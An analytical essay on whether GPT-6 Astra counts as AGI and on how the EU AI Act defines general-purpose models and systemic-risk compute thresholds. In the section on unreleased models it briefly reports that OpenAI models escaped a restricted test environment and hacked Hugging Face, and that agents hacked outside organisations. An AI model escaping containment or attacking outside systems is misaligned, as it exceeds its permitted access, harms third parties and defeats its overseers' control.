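Huang's September post announced AGI without hedging, the third time he had announced it, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March, he was at least answering a definite question. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked when an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, and Huang said that AGI had already been achieved (Fortune, 2026). The September post doesn't mention that test. A stock analyst told Roytburg that Astra might be able to build such a company, but that this was "a hypothetical"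 until somebody did it.

Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI trains on, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that the same post promised 400,000 more of them. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but without a test, readers can only judge his claim by how much they trust him.

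### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which represents researchers who were using the term long before the large companies did, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper starts from the position that no generally accepted test for AGI exists, and compares Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed.

Some of these tests involve conversation or invention, such as Alan Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from its design. Others involve ordinary life. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. In the Robot Student Test it has to earn a degree, and in Nils Nilsson's employment test it has to do the jobs people do. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, it has to pass any test an examiner can build from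 the objects in the room. The list also includes psychometric tests, Atari games, robotics, driving and autonomous science.

Nobody has run most of these tests on Astra. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. Astra's existing scores are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, the skill Brockman stressed at the launch.

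### One benchmark, two scores

People most often cited Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations to fit in its context window.

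| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none beats Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The title goes a bit far, because the adapter preserves Astra's own work and doesn't contain solutions to the games. But Constantin is right about the most widely shared comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% in that harness, which is still an enormous improvement.

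### Intelligence as efficient learning

ARC-AGI grew out of a definition by François Chollet, an AI researcher, who argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data. Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after five hands and the other after 500. They are now equally skilled, but the one who needed five hands learned far more efficiently. Without its weighting terms, Chollet's measure is roughly

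$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{difficulty of the generalisation}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

where "difficulty of the generalisation" means how far the task departs from what the system has already met.

ARC-AGI-3 measures experience by counting the actions a player takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure, and concedes that they have lost it.

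Astra's training doesn't count as actions in the game, though it belongs in the denominator of Chollet's formula. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, makes this complaint about current systems generally. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read much less than we have and would learn better from it. ARC Prize tries to address this by building the games from very basic concepts, so that having read the whole internet should give little advantage. The comparison is fair if those concepts are the only prior knowledge that helps, but nobody can fully check that for a model trained on so much.

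ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No set of games could show that a system can acquire every such skill. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a top score would not prove AGI. It repeated the warning for Astra, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world mostly lacks. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales agrees in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He doubts that a single test for AGI will ever exist, and expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

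ARC Prize uses ARC-AGI-3 to rule systems out. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark in the standard harness, and Astra's 62.7% falls well short.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and in it Marcus and Brundage agree that if AI managed eight of them, that would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

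| Who can do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

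Under the rules of the bet, ten completely separate systems don't count, but developers may tailor a system to a task within reason, using around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. A panel of judges decides the outcome and may take months. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if he does.

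A system that can do everything on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do scores only six points. It needs two more from the hardest group, for example by writing a prize-winning book and formalising proofs that few mathematicians could formalise. Probably no living person could do eight of the ten. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a comment from the market research company Forrester, therefore accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts of AGI towards superintelligence.

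The charge applies only to a definition, and Marcus and Brundage don't offer the list as one. They treat eight passes as strong evidence for generality and don't say that fewer would show its absence, just as failing to win a Nobel Prize doesn't show that somebody isn't a physicist. Roytburg blurs this distinction by presenting the list, which includes writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, as a way of spelling out what a "well-educated adult" can do. That turns the list into a requirement, which nearly every well-educated adult would fail. People made the opposite mistake with ARC-AGI-3 when they took Astra's result as proof that it was AGI, because the test can only show that a system isn't.

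### Twelve verdicts on one model

Two other definitions support the claim that Astra is AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but not very good. On this view, AGI arrived when systems mastered language, because they could then attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He and Peter Norvig had already said in 2023 that AGI had arrived.

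Forrester published its own definition of AGI in August 2025, so it can't have tailored the definition to Astra. It describes AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by teaching itself, collaborating and building tools, and expects AGI to arrive in four stages. Forrester judges that Astra has reached the lowest stage, "competent AGI".

| Definition or test | Is Astra AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
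| An open-ended range of tasks, through language (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes | Chatbots of 2023 already qualified |
| "Emerging AGI" in DeepMind's levels | Yes | Chatbots of 2023 already qualified |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Yes | It builds its own tools and learns within a session |
| "Competent AGI" in DeepMind's levels | Cannot tell | The levels come without a task list or a pass mark |
| OpenAI's charter | Cannot tell | "Most" work has no agreed measure |
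| Fridman's billion-dollar company | Cannot tell | Nobody has tried it and reported the result |
| Psychometric score of 100% | Cannot tell | Nobody seems to have published a score, though its lack of lasting memory points to no |
| Metaculus's lists | Cannot tell | Nobody has shown Astra passing either one |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Cannot tell | The judges have not ruled |
| ARC Prize's definition | No | It scored 62.7% where an AGI should succeed |
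| A system that learns from less than people do (Bach) | No | Its training took more than 100,000 chips |
| Wozniak's coffee test | No | It has no body |

The charter row would have been easier to fill in if OpenAI had published results for all its own benchmarks of economic work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reports that one was missing from the launch. In its coverage of the launch, Fortune (2026) described the charter as requiring *all* economically valuable work, which is a far higher bar than the charter's "most".

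To say that AGI has arrived with Astra, Huang needs a definition that Astra meets and earlier models don't. Two of the three definitions that Astra meets also include chatbots from 2023, so by those definitions AGI arrived three years before he said it had. Only Forrester's definition remains, and it is weaker than it looks. Its lowest stage requires a system to carry out related tasks over days, notice gaps in its own knowledge and refine its own work, but only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is an odd standard for general intelligence. Forrester also finds that Astra barely passes the threshold on two of the three abilities and collaborates only to a limited extent.

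The economist Basil Halperin proposes using real interest rates as a sign of AGI that doesn't depend on a company's announcement. Halperin told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Growth of 10% a year would mean real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, and Astra's release added little. But this tests only what investors expect, and they could fail to recognise AGI or mistake a lesser system for it.

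### What counts as the system

Whether Astra is AGI depends on whether the name means the model alone or the model with its tools. In a third ARC-AGI-3 set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because the human players it tested had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

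By the same reasoning, the adapter seems a fairer way to compare Astra with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, and they would also do worse if they could keep only written notes between moves. The standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models. Brockman, like Burnell and colleagues, would judge the whole system, and calls it a detail whether it remembers through its parameters or a scratchpad. But Forrester points out that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends, and a colleague who forgot every project would be a problem whichever kind of memory had failed.

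A third candidate for AGI is a company's models taken together. Within days of the launch, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society notes that the proof still needed independent scrutiny. It also says, rightly, that the proof is evidence about OpenAI and not about Astra's ability to find such proofs. OpenAI could therefore have AGI even if Astra is not AGI.

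A drafter should choose which systems to assess according to the definition's purpose. A safety rule should cover the model combined with the best software anyone can attach to it, because users will attach that software. A contract that depends on what a company has achieved should include the company's unreleased models.

### Why the definitions disagree

Aguilera Briones had examined a similar claim three months before Astra, using a procedure called DAF-AGI. The procedure sorts definitions into families by what they count as an achievement, and rates each family as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether people can turn it into a test, whether it requires breadth, whether it specifies if the system must act on its own, whether it specifies the comparison group, and whether its meaning will stay the same over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from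 a verdict, who certifies it, who can check it and who may change it.

The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones assembled it from common arguments and did not attribute it to anyone in particular.

| What the family counts | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|
| Performance on a set of tasks | It can, if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough |
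| Replacing human labour | Undetermined without evidence about jobs |
| Position on a scale of levels | No, only "Emerging" |
| A full profile of mental abilities | No, because of gaps such as memory |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |

The performance family has the worst ratings of the five, with "partial" for testability and "low" for everything else. The person making the claim can choose the tasks. The claim also gains prestige from the phrase "well-educated adult", but the psychometric definition requires matching such a person across the whole profile, not just on many tasks.

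Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry got 24% on the previous ARC benchmark. Astra has made the ARC evidence out of date, although ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI. The audit is less dated, because Brockman and Huang wrote no criterion, certified the result themselves, sell the products concerned and offered no way to appeal.

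Aguilera Briones explains the disagreement with an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who in 1956 described "essentially contested concepts" such as art and democracy. To call something art is partly to praise it, so people who agree on every fact about a painting can still disagree about whether it is art. To call something intelligent is also to praise it. If AGI is such a concept, more evidence about what models can do won't end the argument. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, one of which is that the rival sides recognise a common exemplar.

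However, evidence has settled quite a lot. A machine that could do everything any person can do, as cheaply and after as little practice, would satisfy almost every definition in the table of verdicts on Astra. This would end the argument for most purposes, whatever Gallie's theory predicts. Aguilera Briones's best answer is that contracts and laws have to operate before such a machine exists, while the definitions still conflict. Supporters of the arrival claim may say that the demanding definitions are absurdly strict, and Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument. But it is an argument for choosing one definition over another, and supporters should make it openly and declare their interests.

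### Does vagueness show that AGI isn't real?

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, holds that a target gets vaguer as one approaches it, and that this doesn't mean it wasn't real. A mountain has a clear outline from 50 kilometres away, but a walker in the foothills can't say which step is the first one on the mountain. This fits Brockman's account that OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

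The Chinese commentary *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (Huxiu, 2026) argues that AGI hasn't arrived, because the dispute over AGI would have stopped if a model had really crossed the threshold. This doesn't follow. Historians agree that the Industrial Revolution happened, even though they disagree by decades about when it began.

A stronger objection to Irving is that a target that doesn't exist can also become vague as we approach it. Nineteenth-century biologists who looked closely for a vital force found many separate chemical processes and no single thing that they had been approaching. General intelligence could turn out to be like the mountain or like the vital force, and we can't tell which from vagueness alone. An uncertain boundary does little harm if it covers a few months, but here the "yes" verdicts go back to 2023 and some of the "no" verdicts may last for decades. That range is too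 wide for a law that has to take effect on a specific date.

### Drop the word or vote on it

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue that people should stop giving credence to AGI. In *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), they say that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the companies using them. They also say that it draws public money towards data centres and helps executives argue against regulation. They advise asking anyone who promises or threatens AGI which social problems the talk covers up. Huang's post is a nearly perfect example of what they criticise, and even Sam Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

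The best reply is that a word can be useful to sellers and still refer to something. Sellers marketed vegetables as "organic" for years before governments wrote standards for the term, and those standards gave buyers a way to catch cheats. Some definitions of AGI are also precise enough to count against a seller's claim, as ARC Prize's did within hours of the launch. And dropping the word wouldn't remove the models, which have become much more capable since Hanna and Bender described chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words. Their argument is stronger against using "AGI" as a legal trigger, since a legislator can follow Schuett's advice and name the risk instead.

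Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, agree that definitions of AGI carry values but don't consider this a defect. A definition that counts only paid work treats unpaid care as less important, and one that leaves out physical tasks values mental work above physical work. They regard these as political choices on which people may legitimately differ. A few companies now make these choices for everyone, and the three want more people to take part, through open and democratic processes that suit each context.

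Participation can settle what a definition should value, such as whether caring for the sick counts. Somebody still has to test whether Astra would do it well, and a public process may take longer than a model stays in use. A majority could also adopt a definition that nobody can apply, though Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can fairly answer that companies and laboratories have already done so without public participation. Their proposal works best for slow decisions, such as what a country wants from AI in its schools, and worst for urgent ones, such as what to do about a newly released model.

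Brockman and Huang gave no defining mark of AGI when they made the claim, so nobody can show that it includes too much, too little or nothing. Others supplied marks. Mastery of language includes too much to announce a new era, because the chatbots of 2023 had it. Marcus and Brundage's list works as they intended, but as a definition it would include far too little, since it would leave out almost everyone alive. ARC Prize's games include too much if a high score is enough to qualify. A machine could meet any of these marks, and a robot could pass the coffee test.

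## The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model

GPT-6 Astra is clearly a general-purpose AI model under the European Union's AI Act, whether or not it is AGI. The Act, which became law in 2024, doesn't use the term AGI. Its threshold for a general-purpose AI model is low enough that the chatbots of 2023 met it. Developers of models that meet it have legal duties, which have applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

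### Two layers of duties

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk, based mostly on what people would use them for. Sorting by use doesn't work well for a language model, because the same model can mark exams, write malware and plan a holiday. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

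Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. The developer must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A small firm that builds a legal-advice app on someone else's model, for example, needs to know what the model does badly. This layer of rules is therefore meant for models that many other products depend on.

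Article 51 adds a stricter category for models with "systemic risk", such as the risk of helping someone make a biological weapon or of escaping human control. It covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

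| | General-purpose AI model | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mark in the Act | Significant generality and a wide range of tasks | Capabilities at the level of the most advanced models |
| Numerical proxy | Over 10²³ FLOP, and generates language, or images or video from text | Over 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Source of the number | Commission guidelines, which are not binding | Article 51 |
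| What can override it | The model's actual generality | The developer's rebuttal, or designation by the Commission |

### From generality to a number

"Significant generality" is about as vague as the "most" in OpenAI's charter, but developers have to know whether the law applies before they release a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give them an indicator they can check easily, because the Commission decided that models and their uses vary too much for a precise list of required tasks. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech), or images or video from text.

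The compute threshold is based on a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law. Under this recital, models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. Training compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and says it may use benchmarks in future. It singled out language because models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

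In its April 2025 draft, the Commission proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP. Several of the billion-parameter models it used as reference points had been trained with less than 10²³ FLOP. It later dropped those models from the list because academics and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research, and it didn't consider them typical of what the Act should cover. That is a reason to spare universities the paperwork, but it isn't evidence about generality, since who trained a model doesn't affect what it can do. A company's model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP also falls below the current threshold of 10²³.

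### Estimating training compute

For large language models, the European Commission gives a rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here *C* is training compute, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes during training. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to about six.

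One of the Commission's unnamed examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

$$6 \times (3.8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7.5 \times 10^{22}$$

Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a chatbot small enough to run on a phone, was trained with a quarter less compute than the threshold, although it has nearly four times the number of parameters given in the recital. It can answer questions, summarise documents and write simple programs, so it would be hard to call it narrow.

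| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | At least a billion parameters? | Over 10²³ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Yes | No |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | No | Yes |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |

Model C has less than a sixth of Model A's parameters but processed eleven times as many tokens. As a result, Model A meets the recital's threshold but not the Commission's indicator, while Model C meets the indicator but not the threshold. The token count also includes repeats. The developer of another example model trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the formula treats this like training on 10 trillion different tokens.

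Developers can instead estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission's example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on chips with a top speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chips ran at half their top speed, the total is 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the threshold. At 45%, it would be 0.97 × 10²³, just below. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so the developer could honestly report either figure. Any numerical threshold has borderline cases, but they matter less here because the first layer's duties are mostly paperwork.

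### The Commission's own test cases

The guidelines include ten examples that can be used to test the indicator. All but one of the models took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the threshold.

| Model | Meets the indicator, according to the Commission? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad internet text | Yes | Probably |
| Narrow language model (10²² FLOP) | No | No |
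| Transcribes speech | Yes | No |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No |
| Raises the resolution of images | Yes | No |
| Fills in damaged parts of images | Yes | No |
| Makes music from lyrics | Yes | No |
| Makes sound effects, including poor speech | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | No |

Seven of the Commission's ten examples meet the indicator, but six of those seven are not general-purpose. The Commission picked awkward cases, and most models with this much training are probably broad language models, so this proportion is not the indicator's error rate. The examples do show why the indicator includes too many models. A model that transcribes speech and a model that answers questions about tax law both produce text, but only the second needs a wide range of abilities.

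The two image-editing models arguably don't meet the indicator. Its wording covers models that turn text into images, whereas an upscaler turns a small image into a larger one. The European Commission seems to have read the indicator as covering any model that generates images. The Commission excludes upscalers under either reading, but a developer of a broader image editor might want to know which one applies.

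The indicator correctly excludes the chess and weather models, but it does so because they produce no language. Suppose a company used 10²⁴ FLOP to train a robot controller that could cook, clean, lay bricks and repair bicycles, but whose only output was movement. The indicator would also exclude this model, despite its wide range of tasks. None of the ten examples is a general model that fails the indicator, though Phi-3-mini would have been a good one.

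### When generality overrides the number

Paragraph 20 of the guidelines deals with the exceptions. Read literally, its first sentence means that a general-purpose AI model that meets the indicator but lacks generality is not a general-purpose AI model, which is a contradiction. The second sentence means that a general-purpose AI model that misses the indicator but is general is a general-purpose AI model, which is trivially true.

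This is almost certainly a slip, and deleting "general-purpose" from the start of each sentence fixes it. The definition then excludes models above the threshold that aren't general, such as the transcription model, and includes general models below it, such as Phi-3-mini. This corrects both faults of the indicator.

Śrīharṣa's circularity objection applies to the repaired paragraph too. The Commission introduced the number because developers couldn't easily tell whether a model had significant generality, but they have to judge exactly that to use the exception. This does no harm for a transcription model, which clearly does only one thing. It matters more for a model that writes, explains and translates computer code but does nothing else. The Commission counts code as text, so the model would meet the indicator. Whether the exception applies would then depend on whether programming is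 one task or many, which is the sort of question the Commission introduced the number to avoid.

The word "exceptionally", which appears in both sentences, suggests that anyone who departs from the indicator needs a good reason. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission likewise says that the indicator is "not an absolute rule". Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, so the number gives developers a good prediction of how the Commission will act, but not a legal guarantee.

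This is a reasonable compromise for documentation duties, as long as exceptions are rare. It is like Schauer's restaurant keeping its "no dogs" sign but letting guide dogs in.

### Models that have not reached the market

Article 3(63) ends with an exception for models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. This makes sense for the documentation duties, because other companies cannot build on an unreleased model. The exception suits the systemic-risk duties much less well, because a model can do damage during testing.

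In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

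The Commission's guidelines, however, treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, and developers of models with systemic risk have to manage the risks from then on. A developer that expects to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The Commission therefore expects safety work on a model that may not yet be a general-purpose AI model under the wording of Article 3(63). A developer that plans to sell the model can satisfy both texts by starting that work early. The requirements are less clear for a model that the developer never means to sell, such as the internal model that OpenAI credited with its Navier–Stokes proof.

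The European Commission closes part of this gap by treating some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when the model is essential to a service the company provides to others. An unreleased model that runs a company's customer support would probably count, but one used only for in-house research probably wouldn't, even if it were the company's most capable model.

### Ten to the twenty-fifth

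Negotiators set the Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, in 2023, when very few models exceeded it. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. In late 2026, Llama 3.1 is no longer among the most advanced models.

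DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released five months later, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. An estimate that counts only the parameters in use puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's published tests, it beat Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks and was close to the best American models of the time.

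| Model | Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP? | Better of the two on most tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |

No compute threshold can cover DeepSeek-V3 without also covering Llama 3.1, the weaker model, because Llama 3.1 used more training compute. A threshold between the two covers only Llama 3.1, and any other threshold treats them the same. If the EU raised its threshold to the 10²⁶ used in some other jurisdictions, it would no longer cover Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek-V3 would be even further below it. Developers can also get more ability from less training compute by training a small model on a large one's outputs, or by letting a model reason for longer when it answers.

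It is hard to say how many models now exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, because many developers don't publish their compute. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) attributes a count of more than 30 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute. The same website gave a figure of 12 a month earlier, so the count is rough at best. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

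The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has become outdated because it is fixed, while the European Commission interprets "the most advanced models" as a level that rises as AI improves. Suppose that 40 models now exceed the threshold and eight of them are at the frontier. The presumption that a model above the threshold has frontier capabilities would then be wrong for four out of five models, and that share would grow as more models are released.

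How much this matters depends on what the stricter layer is for. If it is meant to watch for new dangers, which are most likely to appear first in the best models, 10²⁵ FLOP covers too many models. If it is meant to cover every model that could cause a catastrophe, the rising level is the bigger problem. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent in 2026 will still be able to in 2029, when it is far behind the frontier. Defences do improve in some areas, since companies fix the software flaws that an older model can find, but people remain vulnerable to nerve agents.

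The Act leans towards the first purpose, because it defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for another reason, to reduce the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI known for warning about its risks, also supported a revision, so the case for one doesn't rest only on industrial policy.

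The two thresholds also differ in which computation counts towards the total. For 10²³ FLOP, developers count only the arithmetic that directly changes the model's parameters. For 10²⁵, they also count computation for other work, such as generating artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the computation used for all 100. Developers needn't count the computation used to generate data that are publicly accessible. A developer that spent 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on training and 2 × 10²⁴ on generating data would therefore exceed the threshold if it kept the data private and fall below it if it published them, even though publishing them wouldn't make the model less dangerous.

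The rule is even more generous to companies that modify somebody else's model. According to the European Commission, they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is 10²⁵ FLOP, which under the Act is considered enough to train a frontier model from scratch. Removing a model's safety training would need only a tiny fraction of that.

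### Rebuttal and designation

The Act has ways to correct both over-inclusion and under-inclusion. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model doesn't belong in the stricter tier, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can attach evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This makes 10²⁵ FLOP a rebuttable presumption, with the burden of proof on the developer. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe. That seems right, because the stricter layer requires safeguards, and a developer shouldn't be exempt from a requirement because it promises to meet it. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the developer's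 argument.

A developer that trained something like Llama 3.1 today could rebut the presumption fairly easily, and so could many others. The Act describes successful rebuttals as exceptional, but they would become routine if four out of five models above the line are behind the frontier. People who understand the models have to assess each rebuttal, and according to Uuk's newsletter, the AI safety unit of the Commission's AI Office has only about 40 people, who also have to run investigations. A developer whose model was at the frontier when the developer notified the Commission has a different problem. The guidelines assess the model as of that date, and they describe later reassessments only for models that the Commission itself has designated.

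The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. To do so, it has to find, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model matches the most advanced ones in capability or impact. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission could have included DeepSeek-V3 by designating it, but only after someone had noticed the model. The stricter duties start only when the Commission informs the developer, by which time people may have been using the model for months. If the developer has published the parameters, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

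There seems to be no official record of the Commission designating a model under the AI Act, or changing the threshold, since its enforcement powers began in August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announces ChatGPT's designation under a different law, which regulates online platforms and search engines with very large audiences.

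The Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without reopening the whole law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Reviewing the threshold alone could reduce the over-inclusion, but the Commission would need better criteria to capture efficient models that fall below it.

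### Measuring capability, danger or reach

The Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned outside experts to work on alternatives and published six studies in 2025. The studies give the experts' opinions and don't bind the Commission.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, would measure capability directly. They take models' scores on several benchmarks and use a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the weighted combination that best captures how the models differ overall. In their worked example, with four benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, each scored from 0 to 1, the result is

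$$\text{Score} = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98P - 5.25$$

where *K*, *S*, *M* and *P* are the scores in that order. A regulator then picks a reference model that is just capable enough to include. With OpenAI's GPT-4o in that role, the threshold is 0.99.

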